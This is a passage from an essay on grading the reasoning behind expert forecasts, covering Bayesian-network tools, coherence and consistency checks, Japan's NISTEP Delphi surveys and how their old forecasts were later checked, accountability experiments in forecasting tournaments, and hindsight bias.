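A second positive result raises the probability to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49%. People find this last step, called explaining away, surprisingly hard. Grading premises requires the same step. Once a subsidy explains strong sales of solid-state cars, the sales are no longer good evidence that the cells became cheap.

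Korb, Nyberg and colleagues tested the system on three problems over five weeks in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone. Those working alone had ordinary office software and could also use pen-and-paper methods for probability. Outside raters marked the reports. The teams' average mark was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations above the individuals'. If the individuals' marks followed a bell curve, even the smaller gap would put the average team ahead of 92% of them.

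The comparison can't separate the effect of BARD from the effect of teamwork, because the BARD users worked in teams and the others did not. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to costs and the difficulty of recruiting. People also dropped out, leaving only 23 in the control group. An earlier test avoided the teamwork problem by having everyone work alone, and the 29 people who used BARD still scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the 30 who did not. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, which reports that test, explains that the overall score included credit for background information and explanations, but BARD users also scored higher on the probability questions alone.

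Like the SWARM problems, though, these puzzles came with all the necessary numbers. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly but cannot check whether they are the right ones. The engineer would still have to estimate the 80% herself.

### Checking that the number follows from the reasons

A simpler check asks only whether the forecast points the same way as the arguments. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, turn this into a calculation. Forecasters vote on arguments for and against an event. In the simplest case, an argument they accept has a strength of 0.5, and one they reject counts for the other side with the same strength. The strengths on each side combine as

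1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…,

so each extra argument adds less than the one before. The event starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by half the difference between the sides.

Suppose the engineer accepts two arguments for her forecast, about scrap and price, and one against it, that regulators may halt sales. The arguments in favour combine to 0.75 and the one against stays at 0.5, so the event ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Because this is above 0.5, the rule requires a forecast above some starting probability, which could be 50% or a prediction market's figure. If it is 50%, her forecast of 70% is coherent, but 40% would not be. The rule treats all accepted arguments as equally strong, so an engineer who accepted the same three but thought a ban nearly certain would break it by sensibly forecasting 5%. An earlier version, in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022),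 instead checked whether changes in a forecast matched the reasons for them.

Gorur and colleagues tried their rule on 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024. Dropping incoherent forecasts moved the average closer to a benchmark from a market or forecasting site on all three questions, as long as the rule used that benchmark as its starting probability. On whether England would win football's European Championship, the average went from 38% to 35%, against a benchmark of 20%. On whether Labour would win a majority at the general election, it went from 61% to 63%, against 95%. England lost the final and Labour won its majority, so both averages also moved slightly closer to the actual outcome. However, only 6 of the 54 Labour forecasts survived the filter. In real use, there may also be no market to provide a starting probability.

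They also had four language models judge 2,923 statements drawn from 595 questions on Good Judgment Open. With one argument on each side, the filter raised every model's accuracy but discarded at least two-fifths of the answers. GPT-4o-mini improved the most, from 69% to 80%. Most of the statements were probably false, though, because many questions had several possible answers. If one answer to each question came true, a model that rejected every statement would also have been right 80% of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from discarding answers in which a model wrongly said yes.

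People don't reliably apply the rule on their own. Gorur and colleagues showed 46 online participants a fictitious forecaster's votes and forecasts. The participants accepted 44 of the 56 forecasts that satisfied the rule, but also 76 of the 128 that broke it. Gorur and colleagues take this as a reason to filter forecasts automatically. The result could equally mean that the rule leaves out something people care about, such as how strong each argument is. Still, the fit between forecast and reasons had the largest weight in Karvetski and colleagues' machine scoring, so a mismatch looks like a useful warning.

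*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) compares a forecaster's answers to logically related questions, which also allows scoring before the outcomes are known. In the funding example, an expert who gives 30%, 80% and 10% but 45% overall has made a mistake somewhere, because the first three figures imply 31%. An overall answer of 31% would be consistent, but all four estimates could still be wrong.

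### Tournaments that test explanations

Tetlock has long wanted tournaments to do more than rank forecasters. In a 2015 class published by Edge, he noted that tournament questions have to be small to have clear answers, and proposed grouping them so that together they help answer a large question. Karger and colleagues develop this into a plan for "second-generation" tournaments, which would also reward people for finding early indicators and writing explanations that help others. The indicators in a group should be closely related to the distant outcome but only loosely to each other. By this standard, the engineer's two premises overlap too much, and she would learn more by replacing one with a premise about safety rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have since arranged such questions into simplified Bayesian networks. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues,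 2024) tried this method on the debate about AI risk.

Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring for judgments that nobody can check for decades. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers. The answers may concern an event in 2050 or how insightful an explanation is, and the teams get their scores within days. But two teams with the same mistaken belief would predict each other perfectly. Karger and colleagues call the measure a silver standard and would rely on it only where tests against real outcomes show that it works.

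The 2022 tournament on long-term risks, described by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, paid people to share their best arguments. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), especially about AI. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's view. Rewarding explanations was evidently not enough to settle the disagreement, though nobody can yet say which side should have moved.

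Bets on premises might be more informative. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, propose that rival schools agree in advance which results would make them more or less confident, and stake their reputations on the outcome. Suppose optimists about solid-state batteries put the chance that scrap will fall at 80%, and pessimists put it at 20%. An onlooker who initially thinks the two schools equally likely to be right should give the optimists an 80% chance of being right if scrap falls, and the pessimists an 80% chance if it doesn't. If both schools had put the chance at 80%, the result wouldn't help the onlooker judge which was right.

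Losers may not honour such bets, so Tetlock and colleagues later proposed "Lakatosian scorecards" to hold them to the terms. The name comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists could reasonably patch a theory after a failure if the patched version predicted something new.

### Which premise was at fault?

Early in the 20th century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions together, because the prediction depends on all of them. If the prediction fails, the experiment shows only that at least one assumption is wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues see the same difficulty in psychology, where theories consist of many claims that are stated in ordinary language and hard to separate. If the engineer's cars do not sell, she can blame whichever premise she cares about least.

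Scorers who wait until afterwards to decide which near misses deserve credit can change how groups of forecasters compare. In their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues rescored old forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' lead over the generalists grew when they counted Iran as having got the bomb before 2022, and vanished when they counted a nuclear war.

Writing the premises down in advance removes much of this freedom, because the factory's figures will show whether scrap fell, regardless of sales. But no list of premises is complete. Suppose the invented product had arrived after 11 years instead of 8.0. The true rate and the true viable cost would still account for only 8.0 years, and the other 3.0 would have to come from something the expert left out, such as a safety ban. Error attribution should report that remainder separately instead of spreading it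 over the stated premises.

Even the original example has two explanations that fit the dates and costs equally well. The cost reached 20 after 5.6 years, but the product sold in quantity only after 8.0 years. Buyers may have waited for the cost to fall to 10. Or 20 may have been low enough, and firms took another 2.4 years to build their factories, in which case the expert was right about the threshold but forgot about construction time.

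Given this kind of ambiguity, *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) concludes that in world politics a theorist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether the theory is true, because other things are never equal, but good evidence of how far to trust the theorist's policy advice. A carmaker could use the engineer's record in the same way. For the invented product, it would also help to measure demand in the sixth year. If buyers were already queuing at a price based on a cost of 20, the expert was right about the threshold and the factories were late.

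## Past technology surveys checked against what happened

Japan has the longest unbroken series of national technology forecasts, and its experts have since checked them. The government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking when particular technologies will arrive, mostly within the next 30 years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over with the fifth survey, published in 1992. The twelfth survey covers about 836 topics and extends to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for participants, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

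A topic is a short description of something that does not yet exist or that few people use. One topic from 1992 was the development of an HIV vaccine. The experts' median forecast was 2003, but there was still no vaccine in 2009, when NISTEP had the old forecasts checked.

### How panels judged the old forecasts

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes the check, which covered the first five surveys. These contained 4,320 topics, many repeated from one survey to the next. Twelve expert panels divided up the topics and judged each one fully realised, partly realised or not realised. "Partly realised" could mean either that only some of what the topic described had happened, or that the topic had come true on one reading of its wording but not another.

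Yokoo's Japanese original, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), adds that the panels reached their verdicts by discussion. For each unrealised topic, they chose reasons from a list of five: technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology and low need.

About 70% of the topics had come about at least in part, a share known as the surveys' realisation rate. The panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because it can be hard to determine when a technology arrived. A technology that experts forecast for 1985 therefore counts as a success even if it arrived in 2005. By this standard, the battery engineer's forecast for 2032 would pass a check in 2050 even if carmakers took until 2045 to sell 100,000 solid-state cars in a year.

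The rate also depends heavily on the partial cases. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a follow-up study of realisation rates, gives the verdicts on each survey about 20 years later.

| Survey | Year of the check | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
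| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The realisation rate of the 1992 survey is 68% if partly realised forecasts count as successes, 10% if they count as failures, and 39% if each counts as half a success.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but this doesn't mean that Japan's experts got worse at forecasting, because the mix of topics also changed. The experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realised soon, compared with less than 2% in the fifth, and Yokoo found that topics with early expected dates were realised more often. The share of topics about the widespread use of a technology also rose, from 19% in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. There is no exact point at which use becomes widespread, so panels often called these topics partly realised.

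Some of the partial verdicts look generous. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One is artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017 but the panel considered partly realised by the end of 2009. Another is an explanation of why people age and its use in anti-ageing therapy. Research on both had made some progress by 2009, but a stricter panel could easily have judged them unrealised.

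The 70% is therefore fair evidence that the experts picked plausible research directions, but almost no evidence about the accuracy of their dates. Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, similarly find the surveys useful for indicating where technology is heading in the distant future, but more so in some fields than in others.

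A realisation rate also leaves out anything the organisers did not think to ask about. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed important technologies. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* says the government's forecast of how fast mobile phones and smartphones would spread was a major failure.

### Why transport forecasts did so much worse

*Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026) reached a far lower figure for the same series of surveys. It checked 167 transport topics, including high-speed rail and autonomous vehicles, from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, for a total of 647 observations. The forecasts were about 25% accurate, with 26.4% for the first survey round and 23.4% for the second, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

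HSE University, where the researchers work, explains the 25% by saying that three out of four forecasts did not come true. The researchers probably judged this by comparing outcomes with the expected dates, which Yokoo's panels did not do. A train that entered service ten years late would then count as a failure in the transport study but a success in Yokoo's. The difference between the rounds suggests that they used this stricter test. If both rounds covered the same topics, counting which technologies eventually arrived would give the same result for both, because experts changing their dates in the second round does not affect whether a technology arrives.

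The choice of field also lowers the figure. Yokoo's panels found low realisation rates in transport and energy, and high ones in medicine, life science, safety and the environment. Transport infrastructure lasts a long time, and HSE University points out that this delays the adoption of anything new. The two checks also share only the 1992 survey, and the transport technologies named in 2001 have had less time to be realised than those named in 1971. The treatment of partial cases could matter just as much, since it alone can move the rate for the 1992 survey from 68% to 10%. Given these differences, the 25% and the 70% do not contradict each other.

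Accuracy was three percentage points lower in the second round, which Olesia Maibakh, one of the researchers, thinks casts doubt on the idea that repeating a survey improves its estimates. The evidence for this is weak. If the 647 observations were independent and split evenly between the rounds, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Still, the result gives organisers no reason to expect better dates from repeating a survey.

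The study's most useful finding for anyone grading reasons is that forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle stages, when firms first put them to practical use or make early improvements. Forecasts were much more accurate for technologies in early research and for those already spreading. Alexey Sukharev, another of the researchers, suggests that when technologies are in the middle stages, experts find it hard to tell which of several similar ones will succeed commercially. His example is battery cars, which beat hydrogen cars.

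Any forecast of when hydrogen cars will arrive relies on a premise about battery cars, even if it is unstated. The battery engineer's solid-state cells are at a similar stage. Her premise about price compares them with today's lithium-ion cells, but neither of her premises covers the possibility that a third kind of battery will beat both.

### What stopped the technologies that failed

Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, but the pattern differed by field.

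| Field | Reasons the panels gave for unrealised topics |
|---|---|
| Medicine and health | Technical problems in more than 75% of cases |
| Energy, resources, transport, construction, space and the sea | Technical problems and cost, with cost sometimes the most common |
| Communications | A rival technology in about 30% of cases in the 1987 and 1992 surveys |

The English version of Yokoo's article gives the 30% as a share of all failed topics in those two surveys, but in the Japanese original it applies only to communications.

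Social problems and low need were relatively common reasons in the first two surveys, which included many topics about how people live, such as mixing homes and workplaces in a city of a million people. The share of technical problems then grew from survey to survey. The change in subject matter probably explains part of this growth. Timing may also contribute, because by 2009 engineers had had 38 years to solve the technical problems in the first survey but only 17 for those in the fifth.

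The following topics all come from the 1992 survey, and the panels judged all of them unrealised in 2009.

| Topic | Expected | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| An HIV vaccine | 2003 | Technical problems |
| An ISDN network reaching almost every country | 2004 | Rival technology |
| Practical, economic mining of deep-sea minerals | 2006 | Cost |
| Practical disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste | 2009 | Social problems |

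Each of these four forecasts calls for a different correction, which a count of hits and misses doesn't show. The experts on HIV underestimated a scientific problem, so they have reason to give later dates for vaccines against similar viruses. The experts on nuclear waste may have been right about the engineering and wrong about whether the public would accept it. If so, their forecast belongs in the cell for a wrong date and right reasons, at least as far as the technology goes. They would be wrong to respond by giving later dates for every engineering project.

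#### The right need and the wrong technology

The ISDN forecast shows most clearly what scoring the reasons adds. ISDN was a standard for sending calls and data digitally over telephone lines. The experts expected people in Japan to be able to connect automatically to ISDN networks in almost every country by 2004. By then people could exchange data with most of the world, but they did it over the internet.

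Ten years earlier, the 1982 survey had included a topic on an international data network that would cover almost every country and connect directly to Japan's own. The experts expected it in 1994, and Yokoo lists it among the topics that came true. The later forecast described nearly the same service but failed because it also named the technology that would provide it.

The recorded reason for the ISDN forecast's miss suggests keeping the date and being less sure about the technology, whereas someone who knows only that it missed might expect the next kind of network to arrive late as well. For a new forecast, an expert could give one probability that people will have the service by a certain year and another that a particular technology will provide it. If she gives 80% for a worldwide data network by 2004 and 50% for ISDN providing it if it exists by then, the ISDN topic gets 40%. A later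 reader can then see that the 80% was sound even though the ISDN forecast missed.

Solar cells followed a similar course. The 1971 survey included a topic on materials that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the panels judged it realised. The surveys from 1987 to 2005 included a topic on large amorphous silicon cells with the same efficiency, and the panels judged it unrealised. The ninth survey covered large thin-film cells and no longer specified the material.

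#### Problems with the recorded reasons

The five categories are coarse, and more than one can fit the same case. The 1987 survey included electronic newspapers delivered to subscribers by satellite or terrestrial broadcast, with an expected date of 2001. The panel attributed the failure to low need. But people came to read newspapers on the internet, so a rival technology would have been at least as good an explanation. A later reader who sees "low need" might think the experts misjudged what the public wanted, while one who sees "rival technology" might think they misjudged only the means of delivery.

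Some topics failed for several reasons. In 1992, the experts expected early detection and better public knowledge to raise the average five-year survival rate for cancer from 50% to above 70% by 2003. This topic is unusual because it gives two causes as well as a result. The panel listed technical, social, cost and other problems as reasons for the failure but didn't say how much each contributed, so nobody can use the record to attribute the error to particular causes.

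The panels also chose the reasons after they knew the outcome, and only for topics that had failed completely. Nobody recorded why the other 70% succeeded, so the record doesn't show which of those forecasts came true for the right reasons. Nor did the panels record what delayed technologies that arrived 20 years late, because they counted these as successes.

### Dates that kept moving back

Some topics appeared in successive surveys with a later expected date each time. The table shows two of them. Some surveys give two dates for preventing cancer from spreading through the body because medical experts and life science experts answered separately.

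| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer | Controlling city traffic as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 1983 |
| 1977 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 1997 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 1998 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 2003 |

For cancer, the forecast date was always between 15 and 21 years away. In the ninth survey, the experts expected a suitable drug to exist by 2023 and to be in general use by 2032. The forecast dates for traffic control moved back less steadily, and the wording changed between surveys. The 1982 version was the only one the panels judged partly realised. It covered control centred on cars in medium and large cities, while earlier versions covered the largest cities.

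The dates forecast over forty years show that the experts on cancer were too optimistic, but not which of their assumptions were wrong. The experts of 1977 may have expected a drug that later failed in trials, while those of 1992 may have had high hopes for genetics. In that case each group made a different mistake, and the later group could have learned little from the earlier one. Or the experts in all four surveys may have assumed that once biologists understood how cancer spreads, a treatment would follow within a few years. A list of the earlier experts' premises would then have exposed the repeated mistake by the second or third survey.

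One possible cause is that people are too optimistic about their own field. In *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994) warn that specialists involved in a development often give rather optimistic estimates. They recommend also asking well-informed experts who work outside the area.

But adding a few years to every expert's date would be a poor remedy, because the errors go in different directions in different fields. In the 1992 survey, experts did not expect 46 of the life-science topics until after 2010, but the panels judged 29 of these at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Many energy and space topics also had late dates, but only one or two had come about that early. Even if the panels were generous in judging topics partly realised, a correction that suits energy would make life-science forecasts worse.

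Yokoo suspects that the life science experts fell back on the stereotype that such things take a long time. A rater might have noticed this in a written rationale, because "this will take decades" doesn't explain which steps would take so long. A rater couldn't tell from a median date of 2018 whether the experts had estimated carefully or answered out of habit.

### Arguments that disappeared into the median

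The surveys recorded some reasons when experts added remarks to their answers, but the remarks had little influence on the published results. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, give an example from 1986, when physicists discovered superconductors that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. A few months before the discovery, some experts in the Japanese survey had written remarks hinting that such a breakthrough might come early. The organisers published the majority's view, which these remarks could not affect.

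The example is weak evidence because the remarks became interesting only after the discovery. Other experts may have written equally hopeful remarks about breakthroughs that never came, and Yokoo and Koshiba do not count those. To find out whether minority arguments deserve more weight, someone would have to collect all of them, rate them without knowing the outcomes, and see how many proved right.

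#### Livestock cloning

The cloning forecasts show that a median can mislead without the reasons behind it. In 1971, the experts expected that by 2000 scientists would be able to produce genetically uniform laboratory animals from cultures of ordinary body cells. In the sixth survey, they expected livestock cloning from such cells to be in practical use by 2015. In February 1997, just after they had filled in that questionnaire, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell.

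If only the dates are scored, the experts of 1971 look far more accurate than those of 1997. Yokoo cautions in the Japanese original that the 1971 date should be taken to mean only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. They might have given the same year for many things that seemed possible but distant. The experts of 1997 may have done better than their date suggests, because their topic was practical use, and a single cloned sheep does not prove them wrong about that. If they had written down the premise that nobody would clone any mammal from a body cell for another ten years, Dolly would have refuted it within weeks.

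Yokoo blames the method for the miss, because a median can hide the views of a far-sighted minority. NISTEP responded by basing its analysis of the tenth survey, in 2014, on the first round, before the experts had seen one another's answers. Yokoo and Koshiba then looked at what the second round would have changed. The experts kept 85% of their dates for when a technology would first work, moved 11% towards the most common answer and moved about 5% away from it. The median changed noticeably on about a fifth of the topics, mostly to a date two or three years later. The range of dates narrowed on about half of the topics.

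It will take years to find out whether the later dates were more accurate. The first-round answers preserve more of the disagreement, but a wide range of dates doesn't show why the experts disagree.

### Did the experts foresee the obstacles?

The panels' list of what went wrong would be much more useful alongside a list of what the experts had expected to go wrong. If the experts on ISDN had named a rival technology as the main danger in 1992, their wrong forecast would count less against them than if they had worried only about the cost of cables. Yokoo reports the obstacles that the panels identified afterwards but does not compare them with any that the experts had predicted.

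The surveys did ask experts how to bring about each technology. In the 2014 questionnaire, experts chose the measure that most deserved priority, once for making the technology work and once for bringing it into use in society. The table shows for how many of the 932 topics each measure was the most popular choice.

| Measure | To make the technology work | To bring it into use |
|---|---|---|
| Developing skilled people | 238 | 97 |
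| Allocating resources | 566 | 393 |
| Cooperation within Japan and abroad | 53 | 115 |
| Creating the right conditions | 75 | 327 |

These answers give a hint of the obstacles the experts had in mind. They thought that money and skilled people mattered most in the laboratory, and that surrounding conditions mattered much more once a technology had to find a place in society. But experts can choose the same measure based on different premises. An expert who chooses "allocating resources" may think that a known method is expensive, or that nobody has found a method and more teams should look for one. If the technology fails, the panel might record cost as the reason in the first case and technical problems in the second, and the expert's answer would fit both equally well.

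The categories do not match either. None of the four measures corresponds to a rival technology or to low need, so an expert who feared either had no way to say so. The call for participants in the 2024 survey again mentions the points that Japan should address first, along with importance, international standing and date. NISTEP continues to check old topics 20 years on, as in Kuroki and Yokoo's *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (2023). Future panels could learn more from these checks if today's experts also chose the most likely cause of failure from the same five reasons that panels use afterwards.

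Scoring such answers would take some care because some reasons are more common than others. An expert who always blamed technical problems would be right about more than three-quarters of the unrealised topics in medicine, without knowing anything about vaccines. Experts would have to do better than that to earn credit. In communications, a rival technology accounted for about 30% of the failures, so correctly predicting which topics would fail for that reason would be much stronger evidence of insight.

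## What grading does to experts, and what hindsight does to graders

Experts who are graded on their reasons have a motive to write whatever earns credit. Psychologists study such effects under the name "accountability", the pressure of having to answer to someone. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always changes how people make decisions, but not always for the better.

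Process accountability means judging people on how they reasoned, and outcome accountability means judging them on whether they were right. A quality rating is a form of process accountability. A premise check is closer to outcome accountability because it depends on what happened, not on how well the expert argued.

### A tournament that graded reasoning

The experiment closest to grading arguments ran during the last season of ACE, from August 2014 to June 2015. The Good Judgment Project randomly divided 1,850 forecasters into three groups of just over 600. It judged one group on accuracy, one on process, and a hybrid group half on each. Everyone took a 90-minute course in the CHAMPS KNOW checklist and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015.

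Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as forecasting often on each question and putting links in rationales. Forecasters did not know exactly which habits counted. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of their rationales. The process group received these scores monthly, along with an explanatory letter and examples of good rationales. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever questions resolved, about three times a month.

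| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice the Brier scores used so far. A forecast of 50% would score 0.50.

The process group's score was about a fifth worse than the outcome group's. Individual process forecasters were only slightly less accurate, and on a second measure of accuracy the difference could be due to chance. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on the season's early questions, but the outcome group did better on the later ones. The gap between the groups' average forecasts also widened by about 0.04 from the day a question opened to the day it closed. Part of the outcome group's advantage therefore came from revising forecasts as news arrived, which an expert who answers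 a technology survey once cannot do.

A separate group, judged on neither process nor accuracy, scored 0.411, while its comparison group, judged on accuracy, scored 0.282. This suggests that some accountability is better than none, but the researchers warn that the two groups were not well matched. The unjudged group also had no training, though that probably explains little of the gap, since other untrained forecasters scored 0.269 when judged on accuracy.

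In all three main groups, forecasters who reported using the checklist more were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use it, was the least accurate. A habit may be a much weaker sign of skill in people who adopt it for marks than in people who adopt it because it helps them. The process group was also graded on a poor measure, evidently the same ratings that favoured long rationales and hardly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts. The researchers tried only one version of process accountability, and a better grading scale might have done less harm.

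Forecasters in ACE saw dozens of results within ten months, which gave outcome accountability an advantage it lacks in technology forecasting. The battery engineer will see one result in 2032. Premise checks would give her some of that feedback sooner, so the tournament supports rewarding premises that come true more than rewarding well-written rationales. Even rewarding those premises might not help. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

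#### The benefit to readers

Process accountability did make forecasters better at sharing what they knew. When other forecasters read a rationale from the process group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the rationale. Per thousand readings, the process group's rationales would therefore lead to about 90 changes for the better, compared with about 70 for the outcome group's.

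Some readers would have improved their forecasts anyway as the deadline approached, so the rationales may explain only part of the improvement. Still, the hybrid group was nearly as persuasive as the process group and nearly as accurate as the outcome group. For a panel whose members read one another's reasons, judging experts on both process and outcome seems a reasonable compromise.

### Does feedback on reasons improve the next forecast?

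The hybrid group also comes closest to answering this question. Its members received accuracy scores, as the outcome group did, plus monthly grades for their reasoning. If the grades had taught them to forecast better, they should have been more accurate than the outcome group, but they weren't. However, accuracy counted for only half of their score, so the weaker incentive to be accurate may have offset any benefit from the extra feedback.

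Nobody appears to have tested feedback on premises. The ACE scores rewarded diligence and useful writing, whether or not the forecasters' premises came true. Researchers could randomly assign experts to learn either which of their premises came true or only whether their forecasts did, then compare the two groups' next forecasts.

Feedback on probability estimates has had limited effects. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes an 11-session course in which people answered 200 questions per session and then saw how well calibrated they had been. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. People had probably learned to adjust their numbers rather than to weigh evidence better. Learning that a premise failed would give the engineer more specific information than a calibration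 score, but it may not help her forecast a different technology.

### Arguing against oneself

Writing down reasons can change a forecast before anyone grades them, and the effect depends on which reasons people write. Koriat and colleagues gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first listed all the reasons they could think of for and against each answer.

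Listing reasons raised the share of correct answers from 63% to 67% and lowered average confidence from 72% to 70%. Overconfidence, the difference between the two, fell from 9 percentage points to 3.

To find out which reasons had helped, the researchers asked 200 other people to choose an answer, write one or two reasons, and then state a probability. The table compares these answers with those the same people gave without writing reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right.

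| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Calibration improved by a statistically significant amount only among people who argued against their answer. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people think of supporting reasons anyway, but need a push to look for opposing ones. It is less clear whether writing one reason of each kind works worse, since the calibration error of the group that did so also fell by 0.006. Arguing against oneself is also hard. Of the 66 people who had to do it, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the table's second row.

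Overconfidence may be harder to reduce in professionals predicting their own success. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers wrote down why they might not achieve their goals in a case, and their calibration did not improve. Technology experts who forecast their own field are more like these lawyers than like volunteers answering questions about the Sabines. Asking for the best reason against a forecast takes little effort, but an organiser shouldn't count on it to correct overconfidence.

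### Writing for the grader

An expert who knows what a grader believes can tailor an answer to please them. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards.

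In the table, a higher position is more liberal, and higher complexity means that people considered more sides of an issue and the connections between them. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Expected audience | Position, thoughts first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
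| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

In one experiment, people who had not yet taken a position moved towards their audience's political views if they knew what those were. People who did not know thought about more sides of the issue. But once people had taken a position they would have to defend, their thinking became simpler. The experiment measured opinions, not accuracy, and even the group with the most complex thinking scored only about 2 out of 7 for complexity. It still gives organisers a reason to collect an expert's arguments before her numerical forecast, and not to tell her who will grade them.

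Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) concludes that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Publishing a grading scale partly breaks the last condition, because experts can then see what the audience wants.

Much of the laboratory research also favoured process accountability, contrary to the ACE result. Most of those experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers, where good practice fairly reliably leads to success. Forecasting a new technology is more like ACE in that respect.

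Some evidence suggests that professionals also tailor what they say to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would accept rather than the most accurate information. No comparable experiment seems to exist for technology experts.

An expert can also game premise checks by choosing safe premises, for example that carmakers will still sell electric cars in 2030. If she gives this a 99% chance and it happens, she earns an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. Organisers can remove the reward by asking her colleagues to forecast the same premise and comparing her score with that of their median forecast. The colleagues will say 99% too, so she gains nothing.

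### What knowing the outcome does to a grader

Graders have a different problem, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one, but for most of these students the named outcome was false.

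| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across this and three other events, naming an outcome raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 11 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won, and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. A grader who knows that solid-state cars failed might likewise decide that the engineer's remark about fires was the important part of her rationale, and that she should have given it more weight.

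Fischhoff acknowledges that some change of mind is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about what was likely. But people could not set that evidence aside when he told them to. Students told to answer as if they did not know the outcome still raised its probability by 9 points. When they were told to guess what uninformed students would say, the difference was again about 9 points.

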